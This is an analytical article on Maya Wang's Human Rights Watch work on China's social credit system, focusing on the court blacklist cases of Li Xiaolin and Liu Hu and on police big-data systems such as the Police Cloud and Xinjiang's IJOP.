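# Maya Wang on China's social credit system and court blacklists

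## Maya Wang's work and what "social credit" refers to

Maya Wang researches China for Human Rights Watch (HRW), a New York-based organisation that investigates human rights abuses worldwide. Her best-known text on China's social credit system is a December 2017 op-ed about two men, a lawyer and a journalist, who could not buy plane tickets because the Supreme People's Court, China's top court, had blacklisted them. The social credit system is the Chinese government's umbrella programme for recording and sharing data on whether people, companies and officials obey laws and meet obligations, and for rewarding or penalising them accordingly. The court blacklist, one part of this system, is the Supreme People's Court's public list of people and companies that have failed to carry out court orders.

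Wang wrote *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist* (2017) for The Wall Street Journal, which identified her as a senior China researcher. She is now deputy director of Human Rights Watch's Asia division, according to the organisation's staff profile *Maya Wang*. The Tribune's *China deepened nationwide repression in 2025, says Human Rights Watch report* also gives her that title when it reports her comments on the organisation's World Report 2026. Much of her work is on other subjects, including torture, arbitrary detention, disability rights, women's rights, Hong Kong, Xinjiang and Tibet. Her articles in the months after the op-ed, listed on Human Rights Watch's author page *Maya Wang*, dealt with an anti-mafia campaign, the national anthem and Hong Kong's autonomy. Her work on social credit is part of her research on surveillance technology, which also covers biometrics and police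 databases.

These texts, by Wang or from HRW, bear on social credit or on the surveillance around it:

- 12 December 2017: *China's Chilling 'Social Credit' Blacklist*, in The Wall Street Journal (online the evening before).
- 18 April 2018: *Cambridge Analytica, Big Data and China*, for HRW.
- 26 December 2018: Human Rights Watch's *China's Bumbling Police State* (2018), a commentary on how far Chinese surveillance falls short of its ambitions.
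- 16 August 2019: The New York Review of Books' *Data Leviathan*, with Kenneth Roth, then HRW's executive director, on Xinjiang and surveillance elsewhere in China.
- 8 April 2021: Wang's *China's Techno-Authoritarianism Has Gone Global* (2021), in Foreign Affairs, on Chinese surveillance technology abroad.

English-language writing uses "social credit" for four different things: national blacklists and "red lists" of the especially compliant; city schemes that give residents points; scores that private companies run; and the regulation of businesses. The confusion comes partly from *xinyong*, the Chinese word translated as "credit", which can mean creditworthiness with a lender, compliance with regulations or moral trustworthiness, according to *Social Credit in China*, an April 2021 account from New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice. The schemes were still separate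 at that time.

### National lists and joint punishment

Courts, ministries and transport operators each keep their own blacklists, which record specific breaches such as failing to pay a court judgment or smoking on a high-speed train. The penalties depend on the list. Smokers on the railway's list are banned from train travel for six months. People on the court blacklist may not buy what the courts class as luxuries, including flights and high-speed train seats, and the court publishes their names. Red lists carry rewards instead of penalties. Under 2016 guidelines, which the political scientist Minxin Pei summarises in *China's Social Credit System* (2020), people with no violations for three years may get faster handling when they apply for official approvals.

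A blacklist has broad effects because of joint punishment, in which many agencies penalise someone blacklisted by one agency or court. *Rule of Trust*, a 2018 law article by Chen, Lin and Liu, distinguishes four mechanisms in the social credit system: gathering information, sharing it, labelling people, and imposing joint sanctions. A debt case would go through them roughly as follows.

1. A court orders someone to repay a loan, and the person does not. If the court finds that the person could have paid, it puts the name on the blacklist, which anyone can search online.
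2. The court passes the record to data platforms that other government bodies use.
3. Memoranda between the agencies set out what each will do with it. One may refuse a licence, another a public contract.
4. Businesses outside government apply the ban too. When the person enters an identity card number to buy a plane ticket, the booking system finds a match and refuses the sale.

The ticket seller does not re-examine the loan and cannot tell whether the court was right or whether the debtor has since paid. A mistake at the start therefore spreads to every organization that acts on the list. Pei warns that even a fairly small error rate could seriously harm a very large number of innocent people.

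Chen and colleagues grant that the extra penalties may strengthen China's weak law enforcement, but object that they punish people a second time, out of proportion to the original breach and beyond what the law allows for it. Wang's objection in the op-ed is narrower. She accepts that courts may enforce legitimate orders, but objects to penalties imposed without notice or any chance to contest them. The Center for Human Rights and Global Justice notes that publishing offenders' names is not unique to China, since the US Department of Labor does it to companies that break labour law. Its concern is that a blacklist in China makes people obey the law more closely, including laws under which they can be arrested for protesting about working conditions.

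### Rongcheng and the local scoring pilots

The scores that foreign readers associate with social credit come partly from local pilots, in which city governments give residents points or grades under rules that vary by city. Many pilots start every resident on the same score and publish a list of what adds or removes points. In some cities, neighbourhood scorekeepers report residents' conduct to higher authorities.

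Journalists' most common example is Rongcheng, a small city on the coast of Shandong province. Residents start with 1,000 points. The city deducts points for breaking rules, such as traffic rules, and adds them for conduct it approves of. *China Media Bulletin*, a newsletter from Freedom House, an American group that monitors political freedom, cites press reports of residents gaining 30 points for a city award, which they might earn by a heroic act, and of a couple gaining 10 points because their son was serving with the army in Tibet.

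The Tibet case is the more revealing of the two because it rewards a family for a political service rather than for keeping a rule. Freedom House goes further and suggests that city awards can reward repression, citing a 2014 document under which street-level officials received such an award. That document comes from Hefei, in another province, so it shows what a city award can be given for, but not that anyone in Rongcheng gained points this way.

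A high score earns modest rewards. In 2021, the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice counted about a dozen pilots, compared them to club memberships with minor benefits, and noted that few residents had signed up. Rongcheng is also not typical of urban China. Smaller and lower-ranking cities have adopted the more aggressive schemes to raise their profile, while Shanghai has passed local legislation that limits its own. However, the central government chose Rongcheng as one of twelve model cities for social credit in December 2017, the month of Wang's op-ed.

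### Sesame Credit

The best-known private score is Sesame Credit, owned by Ant, an affiliate of the e-commerce group Alibaba. Ant introduced it in January 2015, after the People's Bank of China, the central bank, had allowed private firms into personal credit reporting on a trial basis. Users opt in. The score runs from 350 to 950 and draws on five kinds of data: credit history, ability to fulfil contracts, personal details, behaviour and preferences, and the user's online connections. Ant does not publish the formula. Users with high scores get small loans more easily and can rent a bicycle or book some hotels without a deposit.

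Many early reports treated Sesame Credit as the government's system. Fortune (2015) described the state's plan, with its blacklists and informants, then wrote that the government was letting companies such as Alibaba take the lead in pilot projects. It cited Sesame's scoring of customers by their purchases and hobbies, and quoted Sesame's technology director, who said that someone who played video games for hours would count as idle. The remark was repeated around the world as proof that the Chinese state marked people down for gaming, but Ant never built a gaming measure into the score.

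The confusion had some basis. The central bank authorised eight companies to try out personal credit reporting, and Sesame took points from people who had defaulted on court fines, which linked the court blacklist to a private score. But the bank gave none of the eight its own permanent licence, and *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, from MERICS, a Berlin research institute on China, found that private technology firms were still excluded from developing the official system. Consent was also weaker in practice than "opt-in" suggests. In January 2018 an Alibaba subsidiary admitted to an "extremely stupid" app setting that had shared all users' credit data with Alipay, the group's payment app, by default. The episode appears in MCLC's *Excesses of China's social credit system*, a mailing-list post whose title again attributes a company's conduct to the state's programme.

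### Companies and officials

Business regulation makes up a large share of the system but gets the least foreign attention. Regulators keep records on the firms in their field, covering tax payments, food and drug safety, pollution, pricing and bids for public contracts. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has been the lead coordinator since 2019. Joint punishment applies to companies as it does to individuals. If one agency blacklists a company for failing to pay migrant workers, others may refuse it a licence or a contract. The system also covers officials, whose files contain their annual reviews and disciplinary record and count towards promotion.

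### The 2014 plan and the op-ed's date of 2012

Except for the private scores, all of this goes back in its present form to a single plan that the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in June 2014. The Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers's website carries it in English as *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014). The plan covers government, commerce, society and the courts, and lists problems the system should fix, including food and drug scandals, counterfeit goods, tax evasion and academic fraud. By 2020 the authorities were to have "basically" finished the founding laws and standards and a society-wide network of credit records, and to have rewards and punishments fully operating.

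The plan says less about individuals than about companies, but its provisions for them are sweeping. Credit records are to cover every person in the country, with special attention to certain professions. These include lawyers and media workers, and so cover the occupations of the two men Wang discusses, although the courts blacklisted them over defamation judgments, not over their jobs. The plan also calls for evaluating people's online behaviour, recording their credit rank, and blacklisting those who commit fraud or spread rumours on the internet. Pei considers these online blacklists the most ominous provision, with reason, since the authorities decide what counts as a rumour. The State Council also promised procedures for objections and complaints, which is directly relevant to Wang's charge that the two men had no chance to contest their treatment.

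In the op-ed, Wang wrote that the government launched the system in 2012 and would fully implement it by 2020. The plan also gives 2020, but qualifies it with "basically". The 2012 date is harder to match to a specific event. The Communist Party announced at its 2002 congress that it would build a social credit system. In 2007 the government set up a conference of ministries to coordinate the work and issued its first high-level policy document on the subject, and regional trials followed in 2009. The five-year plan that began in 2011 already mentioned speeding up the work. The court blacklist dates from 2013, and Pei puts the launch of the national programme in 2014.

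Wang's date of 2012 most likely refers to the party's Eighteenth Congress, held that November, at which Xi Jinping became leader. The State Council's 2014 plan opens by citing the congress's call to strengthen "sincerity" in the same four fields, and Pei dates the new momentum behind social credit from Xi's rise. The date is therefore defensible as the start of a political push, but not as the launch of a system. Beside it, Wang quotes a slogan about trustworthy people benefiting everywhere and untrustworthy people meeting restrictions everywhere. The slogan closely resembles wording in the 2014 plan, under which those who break trust are to "meet with difficulty at every step".

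The slip does not affect her account of the two men, but it obscures the order of events. Wang presents the court blacklist as "part of this scheme", yet the court was publishing names a year before the State Council issued its plan. Chinese courts had trouble getting people to obey their judgments and used the list to enforce them, and the larger programme later absorbed the list.

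## Two men on the court blacklist: Li Xiaolin and Liu Hu

Li Xiaolin and Liu Hu both tried to obey the court orders that later put them on the blacklist. Li wrote the apology a court demanded, and Liu sent money for one. According to Wang's Wall Street Journal op-ed, the trouble began in each case when a court decided that this was not enough and did not tell him.

### Li's apology

In 2013 Li, a lawyer, defended a man accused of rape. Li gave a copy of his defence statement to the man's family, who posted it online without his knowledge. The alleged victim sued Li for defamation and won, and in 2015 a Beijing court ordered him to apologise. He sent the court a written apology and forgot about it.

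The next year, on a work trip inside China, he tried to buy a plane ticket with his national identity card. The online system rejected the purchase, which left him stranded more than 1,200 miles from home. He found his name listed among the "untrustworthy" on the top court's website. He learned that the court had dismissed his apology as "insincere", partly because he had dated it April 1, April Fools' Day.

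Three weeks passed before an official talked to him. The court asked for a second apology, he wrote one, and the court took him off the travel blacklist. But he was also on another list, which nobody had told him about and which stopped him from applying for credit cards. By the time Wang published the op-ed in December 2017, the court had told him to write another apology.

### Liu's payment

Liu, an investigative journalist, published an article in 2013 accusing a man of being an extortionist. Two years later the man sued him for defamation and won. The court said it would place an apology in a newspaper on Liu's behalf and at his expense, and Liu wired the money. Months later he found he could not buy plane tickets. A court official only then told him that the payment had not arrived.

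Wang writes that Liu corrected the mistake at once, but the court kept him on the blacklist and asked him to pay several times what a newspaper apology usually costs in similar cases. He sued the court for abuse of power and had received no response by the time of the op-ed.

Liu gave a similar account to the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail, and Kobie (2019) quotes it in the WIRED magazine article *The complicated truth about China's social credit system*. He said there had been "no official advance notification" and that, besides flights, he had lost access to some train lines and to loans, and could no longer buy property. This adds detail to Wang's version but does little to confirm it, since both accounts appear to rest on Liu's word and neither quotes the court's records.

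The two articles also differ on why Liu was blacklisted. Kobie writes that he was arrested, fined and blacklisted because of his work. Wang describes a private lawsuit followed by a dispute over a payment, and she does not allege that the court listed him to silence him. Her account is more specific and presents the case as one of bad procedure, though other factors may have been involved.

### How the court lists people and removes them

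The Supreme People's Court set out how the list works in its *Provisions on Publishing the Judgment Defaulter List* (2013), which took effect that October. An amended version has applied since 1 May 2017, seven months before the op-ed. Li was listed under the first version. Wang does not say when Liu was listed, but he was still on the list after the amended version took effect.

A court may list someone on its own initiative or at the request of the party who won the case. The person must have failed to carry out a judgment, and at least one of six grounds must apply:

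- refusing to comply despite being able to;
- obstructing enforcement with forged evidence, violence or threats;
- evading enforcement through sham lawsuits or by hiding property;
- breaking the rules on reporting one's property to the court;
- breaching a consumption restriction;
- refusing without good reason to carry out a settlement.

In 2013 the court had to find that the person could comply, whichever ground it used. Since 2017 it has needed that finding only for the first ground, so a person with no money can be listed for failing to report property. The amendment also bars courts from listing minors and from using the first ground against people who have given enough security or whose frozen assets would cover the debt.

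How long a name stays on the blacklist depends on the ground for listing. The 2013 rules had no fixed terms, and a court removed a name only after full compliance, a completed settlement or a formal end to enforcement. The 2017 rules set a two-year term for the last five grounds and allow one to three years more for serious violence or several breaches. Listings on the first ground are still open-ended, as China Justice Observer's *7 Tips on the List of Dishonest Judgment Debtors in Chinese Courts* (2018) explains. A person whose apology displeased the court therefore has no fixed end date, unlike someone who forged evidence. Presumably, an open-ended listing is meant to apply pressure until the person complies. After that, the court has three working days to delete the entry.

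A consumption restriction is a separate court order that carries the same travel ban. It also covers other spending not needed for life or work. Chen and colleagues give property, cars, holidays and highly rated hotels as examples. The Supreme People's Court introduced the restriction in 2010, three years before the blacklist, and a court can impose it without blacklisting anyone. People on the blacklist are subject to it in addition to the publicity and joint punishment.

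Both men got around the flight ban by buying tickets in person with their passports. Blacklist entries carry an identity card number, so a passport presumably produced no match. Wang mentions this only as a loophole, but it was risky. If the court had imposed a consumption restriction, each flight could have counted as a breach, which is itself a ground for listing. Under the 2017 rules, a debtor listed on that ground stays on the blacklist for two years. The court may shorten the term if the debtor carries out the judgment, but it does not have to.

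### Wang's four complaints and the rules as written

Wang first complains that the courts failed to notify the two men. If so, the courts broke their own rules. Even the 2013 version required the enforcement notice to warn of a possible listing, and the court to put its decision in writing and serve it on the person. The 2017 version keeps the duty to notify and adds that the decision must give reasons. Chen and colleagues, who cite Wang's op-ed and discuss the 2017 version, are therefore wrong to say that the courts have no duty to notify people.

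The rules are still weak on notice, because a decision takes effect on the day the court makes it, before it reaches the debtor. Even if the court follows every step, he might first learn of the decision from an airline. The court has already told him in the enforcement notice that it is pursuing him, so the usual argument against warning him, that he would move his money, is weak.

Wang's charge of arbitrariness is harder to link to a breach of the rules. Anyone can check whether a debt has been paid, but the rules contain no test for the sincerity of an apology and leave the enforcing court to decide whether the person has complied. The date on Li's apology letter is weak evidence that he was refusing to apologise, as the first ground requires, but no provision ruled out the court's reading. Liu's case involves a similar gap, because the rules do not say how a court should price a newspaper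 apology. If his second payment covered what the judgment required, the court had to remove him from the blacklist, but it could keep him in default by asking for more.

The rules in 2016 also gave Li little recourse. He could ask the court to correct the listing, but an individual generally had to appear in person, which is difficult for someone banned from flying. The court had no deadline for a reply, so the three-week wait was within the rules, which also provided no appeal. The 2017 version gives the court fifteen days to examine a written request and three working days to correct an error. A person whose request fails has ten days to apply to the next higher court, which has another fifteen days to decide.

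The process takes about forty days if everyone uses the full time, and the listing stays in force throughout. Chen and colleagues also object that there is no public hearing and that the person must first persuade the court that made the mistake. Both objections hold even when a court follows all the rules. Liu told The Globe and Mail that "you can report to no one", but after May 2017 this was no longer true under the written rules. Wang does not say whether Liu tried the new review. Liu did sue the court, though the blacklist rules make no provision for such a lawsuit.

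The fourth complaint concerns Li's second list. Credit-reporting agencies keep their own copies of the blacklist entries they receive. When a person complies, the rules require the court to delete its own entry but not to recall those copies. This could explain why Li was able to fly again but still could not apply for a credit card. However, Wang does not identify the second list, and the court's demand for a further apology suggests that the court still had some control over that list.

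### Enforcement and proportionality

Courts had real difficulty enforcing their rulings. Losing parties evaded or resisted enforcement in more than 70 per cent of the cases between 2008 and 2012 in which they had property, according to the Supreme People's Court. The public's top complaint after litigation was that rulings were hard to enforce, according to *Pressure builds for court losers to obey verdicts* (Cao, 2018), a report in the state newspaper China Daily. People who win a case but are never paid are also denied their rights, and Wang accepts that authorities may enforce legitimate court orders.

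Some debtors are very different from Li and Liu. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a man surnamed Gu, from Jiangsu province, who took 25 trips abroad, visited expensive massage parlours and gave large sums to game streamers while under a consumption restriction. He hid his money by linking his parents-in-law's bank cards to the payment app WeChat, through which he made more than 100 transfers of over 10,000 yuan each. A court convicted him of refusing to comply with a verdict. Courts convicted only 4,461 people of that offence in 2025, while closing 10.5 million enforcement cases (Supreme People's Court work report, 2026), so prosecution on that scale cannot replace the blacklist.

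The list does seem to get some people to pay. Chen and colleagues cite a court figure from early 2018 that more than 2.2 million people on the list had paid or settled, but it is unknown how many would have done so anyway.

The flight ban makes sense for a debtor like Gu, because money he spends on a ticket could go to the person he owes. That reasoning doesn't apply to Li, who owed an apology. Keeping him off planes saved no money for the woman who had sued him. The ban served only to pressure him over a letter of apology he had already written once.

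Chen and colleagues call the penalties disproportionate because many have no connection with the original failing. People on the blacklist cannot become civil servants, manage a state-owned company or work in the food and medicine industries. Some courts have put debtors' photographs on street screens, or had telephone companies give them a special ringtone that tells callers about the listing. Chen and colleagues also say that the system catches people who are simply poor along with those who hide their assets. Shutting debtors out of better-paid work also leaves them with less money to repay their debts, which defeats the purpose of the list.

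The penalties also affect children. Under a 2016 agreement between the court and other agencies, people on the blacklist may not send their children to expensive private schools. A defender could say that this only limits the parent's spending, since the child can still attend a state school. That defence is fair if the fees could settle the debt, but poor if the parent's offence is an unsatisfactory apology, because the child then loses a school place without any creditor benefiting.

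### Seven million times

Wang writes, without giving a source, that by 2017 the court had imposed "such punishments" more than seven million times. The word "times" suggests that she was not counting people. The figure is most probably an official total of blacklist entries from earlier in 2017, because the published totals passed seven million before reaching those in the table, but it could also refer to refused tickets.

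Official and press reports often confuse the number of people with the number of cases. Five weeks before the op-ed, Cao (2017) reported 8.87 million people in *Information of 9 million defaulters made public since 2013*. Two months later Cao reported 9.59 million case outcomes, while Chen and colleagues give the same number for people. The difference is large, because one person can lose several cases. In July 2018 the court said that the 7.89 million entries then on display concerned 4.4 million defaulters.

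| Date | Figure | What it most likely counts |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | 8.87 million | entries published since 2013 |
| End of 2017 | 9.59 million | entries published since 2013 |
| July 2018 | 7.89 million | entries on display, for 4.4 million defaulters |
| 2019 | 13 million | entries, though reports spoke of people |
| 2019 | over 20 million | plane tickets refused |
| 2025 | 2.34 million | new listings during the year |
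| 2025 | 2.67 million | removals through credit repair during the year |

The 2025 figures come from *No Easy Way to Repair Credit* (2026), a commentary in the state newspaper Economic Daily, and they also count a person once for each listing. Removals outnumbered additions, which fits the Supreme People's Court's statement that the number of people on the list fell by 5.2 per cent in 2025, after falling for the first time in 2024.

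### Changes up to 2026

In December 2020, the State Council issued the first general response to complaints about excess, available in English as DigiChina's *Guiding Opinions Concerning Further Perfecting Structures to Restrain Trust-Breaking* (2020). The Chinese text requires penalties to have a basis in law and match the seriousness of the fault, and it warns officials against misusing them. The State Council thereby accepted much of the proportionality argument in principle, but the guidance does not undo any particular penalty.

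The courts have since become more selective. In its March 2026 work report, the Supreme People's Court said courts do not list people who truly have no assets, and give debtors who are willing and potentially able to pay a grace period before the penalties apply. The website now hides part of each identity card number, according to Cao. A grace period might have spared Liu the penalties if the court had used it to tell him his money was missing. It would have helped Li less, because he believed he had already complied and disputed the court's opinion of his letter.

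Credit repair, the official term for clearing one's record after correcting a breach, bears more directly on Li's second list. *Detailed Rules on Credit Repair for Judgment Defaulters* (2020), trial rules on the city of Suzhou's credit website, already put hiding a blacklist entry and lifting the consumption restriction under one heading. National measures, circulated in May by the development and reform commission of Chongqing's Yuzhong district (2026), go further. They give people a right to credit repair, with exceptions set by law or central policy. Once a repair goes through, the authorities must stop publishing and sharing the record and lift the penalties at the same time.

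If agencies apply this to court records, a copy of the entry held elsewhere should no longer block a man who has satisfied the court. It is less certain whether the measures bind the courts, because they are an order of the state planning agency and the blacklist rests on the Supreme People's Court's own rules. The planning agency's new national catalogue of credit information does include court enforcement records, according to GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2026), and a companion list limits the basic penalties to 14 kinds. Economic Daily notes that repair is free and warns of swindlers who charge for it.

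None of these changes gives people a hearing before the court lists them. China's financial regulator provides one for a separate blacklist, which covers offences such as loan fraud, under rules that took effect on 1 October 2026. Ni (2026) reports in *Rules Issued on Listing Seriously Untrustworthy Entities* that the regulator must send a written notice before it decides, and that the person may reply and contest the facts. Under such a procedure, Li could have defended his apology and Liu could have traced his payment before either tried to board a plane.

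## The Police Cloud and the Xinjiang platform: how blacklists relate to big-data policing

Courts and regulators publish rules for their blacklists, but people on Chinese police lists cannot look up or contest their entries. *China: Police 'Big Data' Systems Violate Privacy, Target Dissent* (2017), which HRW published in November 2017, three weeks before Wang's op-ed, describes one of the systems behind these lists, the Police Cloud. This set of provincial police databases combines government and company records to trace people and flag those of interest. In 2015 the Ministry of Public Security, which oversees China's police, ordered provinces to build these databases as the basis for a national one. The report quotes Sophie Richardson, then HRW's China director, and does not mention Wang.

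### The Police Cloud

HRW worked mainly from tender documents, in which a police bureau describes what it wants a supplier to build. These documents are from Shandong and Jiangsu provinces and the city of Tianjin, and date from 2015 to September 2017. HRW also used academic and press reports. It chose these places because their documents were public, and because Shandong and Jiangsu claimed to have some of the most established systems in the country.

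In Weihai, a city in Shandong, police planned to combine 63 types of their own data with 115 types from 43 other government departments and industries. The outside data included patients' names and illnesses, the declared contents of parcels, and the names and grievances of petitioners, people who complain to the government, usually about official abuses. In Jinan, the provincial capital, police wanted to search for anyone who had travelled twice with a "person of concern" or gone to internet cafes with such a person more than twice. They also wanted an alert when someone with a home in the city often stayed in a local hotel.

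The police designed the system partly to watch "focus personnel", their term for people who need watching. The ministry has seven categories:

- petitioners;
- those who "undermine stability";
- those involved in terrorism;
- major criminals;
- those involved with drugs;
- wanted persons;
- people with mental health problems who "tend to cause disturbances".

Police can check whether someone is wanted, but "undermining stability" is so vague that local officers can apply it to almost anyone. Tianjin's tender also named "people of certain ethnicity" and Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people, from southern Xinjiang in north-west China.

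Tender documents show what police meant to buy, which may differ from what they got. The best evidence of a working system is a Shandong newspaper article about a service called "Morning at 8", which sends alerts to officers' phones every morning. In September 2015 it alerted officers to a hotel stay by a man with a drug record. The officers looked into his family and found that his sister had been punished for "endangering state security", so police procedure required them to monitor him more closely.

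The police also had trouble getting good data. Human Rights Watch cites academics who found that other agencies resisted sharing data, that officers collected incomplete information, and that records from different programmes were hard to reconcile. Few officers could analyse the data. Two outside experts doubted that police had enough data points to follow large numbers of people in real time. Police could see all hotel, flight and train records, so they could probably reconstruct a past journey more easily than follow a current one. Wang later argued more broadly that Chinese surveillance falls short of its aims.

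### IJOP and the police app

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP) is the police data system in Xinjiang that flags people for investigation. HRW first reported on it in *China: Big Data Fuels Crackdown in Minority Region* (February 2018), with Wang as its spokesperson. HRW drew on police procurement notices, official and press reports, and interviews. A businessman supplied a form he had filled in for IJOP, with questions about how many times a day he prayed and whether the platform had already flagged him.

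IJOP takes in data from cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones, and from officials who visit people at home. One team of these officials wrote that it flagged villagers whose phones had been cut off for unpaid bills. Police held some of the people it flagged in "political education" centres, without charge or trial.

The interviews did not establish how much a flag influenced decisions to detain people. Two people had seen IJOP produce lists of people for police to round up. One had heard police say that some of those on the list would be detained, while the other said that people IJOP flagged "are detained and investigated". Official reports describe officials considering the flag along with other information, such as a person's conduct at study meetings. Wang's statement at the time that big data "enables officials to arbitrarily detain people" fits this evidence, since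 it describes officials as making the decision.

HRW then obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with IJOP. Cure53, a Berlin security company, reverse engineered the app so that HRW could read its code and recreate many of its screens. HRW had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so it saw the forms officials fill in but no real person's file. Wang researched and wrote the resulting report, *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019).

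The app's task for unusual electricity use shows how the process works:

1. IJOP sends an official the name of a person who has used an unusual amount of electricity, with the dates and the meter reading.
2. The official finds out why and picks a reason from a menu, which includes new appliances, renovation, farming and "no explanation".
3. The official decides whether police should investigate further, and gives a reason if so.

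Other tasks concern people who have been abroad "too long", whose phones have gone "off-grid", or who drive a car registered to someone else. Officials must also record whether a person uses any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. Much of this appears to run on simple "if a, then b" rules. Human Rights Watch concluded that the system might be less sophisticated than the authorities had advertised, but it could not tell whether the central platform, which it called "largely a black box", used more advanced analysis.

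Officers at checkpoints have less discretion than the official in the electricity task, who makes the final judgment. When checkpoint equipment recognises someone on a list, the code allows for three instructions: collect information, hold the person for questioning, or arrest them immediately. But the code does not show who put the person on the list or why, so an instruction to arrest may only carry out a decision an official has already made.

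A man HRW calls Alim encountered this system a week after police released him from detention. An alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall, and officers took him to a police station and told him to stay away from public places. They said the list changed every day. Li Xiaolin and Liu Hu also learned they were blacklisted only when they could not buy a ticket, but unlike Alim, they could turn to a court.

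A function's presence in the app's code does not prove that it was used. HRW first reported that the app used facial recognition from Face++, a Chinese company's product, to compare photographs, but corrected this after finding that the Face++ code was in the login function and did not work. Other functions may also have gone unused, although interviews with former residents suggest that several were used, including the phone checks.

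### The Aksu list

The third piece of evidence was a leaked spreadsheet of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, a prefecture in Xinjiang. Radio Free Asia, a broadcaster funded by the US government, gave it to HRW. HRW reported in *China: Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) that the list gave reasons for detention and the batch in which IJOP had picked each person out. One woman was detained for "links to sensitive countries" because she had received four calls from a foreign number. When HRW called the number, her sister answered.

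The court blacklist helped authenticate the spreadsheet. HRW searched the Supreme People's Court's website for nearly 200 identity numbers from the spreadsheet and found two. These matches suggest that the identity numbers were real, but not that the court defaults were connected to the detentions. Members of the Uyghur diaspora also recognised 18 of the names as those of close relatives.

About a tenth of the detainees were listed for "terrorism" or "extremism", and the authorities did not accuse any of them of violence. About four in five of this group were detained because of someone else, such as a relative who had downloaded banned material. Other reasons on the list included being born after 1980 and, in one case, not paying rent on land.

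Daily Sabah's *Computer program in China's Xinjiang arbitrarily selects Muslims for arrest, HRW says* quotes Wang calling the list "the first time we have seen the IJOP in action in detaining people". This goes further than her 2018 statement and overstates the software's role. Human Rights Watch itself writes that officials made the decision to detain. The list also covers only people who were detained, and without knowing how many others IJOP flagged but officials did not detain, nobody can work out how often a flag led to detention.

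An official who had worked with IJOP told HRW that local arrest quotas led police to detain drunks and people who argued with neighbours, and call them extremists. Later, tired officials asked leading questions and wrote on the forms that all was well. On this account, some people went to the camps though no one really suspected them, and others avoided them because an official did not bother to check.

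Separate evidence supports the claim that automated systems sent police out on tasks. The Intercept's *Revealed* (2021), based on millions of leaked police files, describes an order that came through a police automation system in Ürümqi, Xinjiang's capital.

### How the court blacklist differs

The court blacklist and the police systems all use the national identity number to link records from different agencies to one person. In practice, all of them can also penalise people who have had no warning. They differ in most other respects:

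| | Court blacklist | Police Cloud | IJOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | a court finds that someone has not carried out its order | a police category, or a link to someone in one | behaviour or relationships that police consider abnormal |
| Who can see an entry | anyone, online | police | police and local officials |
| Notice | the rules require it | none | none, though an alarm may reveal it |
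| Way to contest it | the court, then the next higher court | none | none |
| Main consequence | no flights, and limits on credit and jobs | monitoring and police visits | questioning, travel limits or detention without trial |

Because the court blacklist is public, it shames people in front of neighbours and employers, but it also lets them find their entries and challenge them. The secrecy of the police systems spares people that shame but prevents them from finding entries to challenge.

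The Chinese terms also differ, although English translations often use "untrustworthy" for both. The court's term, *shixin*, means having broken faith, here by not obeying a judgment. The Aksu list uses *bu fangxin*, which describes someone officials feel uneasy about. A debtor can pay and ask the court to remove his name, but a person on the Aksu list has no way to prove that officials have no reason to feel uneasy about him.

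### Whether data passes between them

The Police Cloud report does not discuss social credit, and HRW's reports on IJOP do not describe blacklist data entering that platform. IJOP draws on banking and legal records. These could include court defaults, but HRW does not say that they do.

Chinese documents show more direct links between courts and police. Under a memorandum of March 2014, the Supreme People's Court sends its blacklist to the Ministry of Public Security and five other bodies, by disc or over a dedicated line. The recipients either record the names in their own systems or tell the businesses they oversee to check for them. The police ministry was due to receive the blacklist more than three years before Wang's op-ed. The stated purpose was to enforce the spending ban and other credit penalties, and the memorandum does not mention using the names to identify suspects.

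Tracking data can also help courts find debtors. In 2021 a court in Quzhou, a city in Zhejiang province, began applying joint punishment through an app it had built with the police and other agencies. A Zhejiang legal newspaper describes how the court used the app against a debtor surnamed Fang, who had registered his BMW in his sister's name. Payment records showed that Fang had paid for the car, and officers searched its movements and found it parked outside a hotel. The newspaper does not identify the source of the movement data, but it was probably the police. In about five months the court penalised 313 people through the app and detained 33.

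The Public Security Bureau in Huzhou, another city in Zhejiang, planned a closer connection between credit records and policing. Its 2019 work plan required officers to upload credit information to the city's platform and to check people's credit records when handling their applications. The plan also included credit files on all permanent residents over 18 and an evaluation of each person to assist policing. It is closer to the system foreign readers imagine than the court blacklist is, but it does not show that officers ever used such evaluations.

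More recent national rules limit what can move from police files into credit records. The National Development and Reform Commission's notes on its 2025 catalogue list 13 kinds of information that may go into public credit records. Agencies may not add anything else, even if they collected it for their own work, unless a law or central policy allows it. A record of whom someone travelled with should therefore stay out. But the catalogue does not stop police from using credit records or limit what they collect for themselves.

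The Chinese documents show courts and police exchanging records, mainly to enforce penalties. They do not show that defaulting on a court judgment makes someone one of the focus personnel, or that a police flag puts anyone on the court blacklist.

MERICS describes a fairly clear division of labour, in which social credit enforces laws in public while systems such as the Police Cloud and IJOP do the political surveillance. In Weihai, for example, the police wanted patients' illnesses in their database, while the city decided to leave even jaywalking out of its credit scores. But a blacklist can also serve political ends without any connection to a police database. In Inner Mongolia, officials threatened to blacklist parents who took their children out of school in protest at compulsory teaching in Mandarin.

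### Wang's account of the connection

In April 2018 Wang discussed the Police Cloud, IJOP and social credit in an article on Cambridge Analytica, a data marketing firm then at the centre of a scandal over its use of Facebook users' information. She called social credit "yet another national big data system". She connects the three systems because the government uses personal data for social control and no effective privacy rules restrain it, but she does not claim that they exchange data.

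That argument holds for the two police systems and, to a lesser extent, for social credit, where safeguards were also weak. The label "big data" fits social credit badly, since MERICS calls it the least digitised of China's monitoring schemes and found local officials recording data in Excel. Wang also describes social credit as a system that rates citizens, which is not how the court blacklist works.

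The legal scholar Jeremy Daum objects to treating social credit as a stand-in for all Chinese data technology. In *Untrustworthy*, he argues that social credit brings existing government records together under identity numbers but barely expands what the state collects. He also warns that confusion over social credit can distract from the crisis in Xinjiang. Wang's article avoids that problem by describing the detentions there before turning to social credit, but a reader could still conclude that the three systems work in much the same way.

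### Lawful, necessary and proportionate

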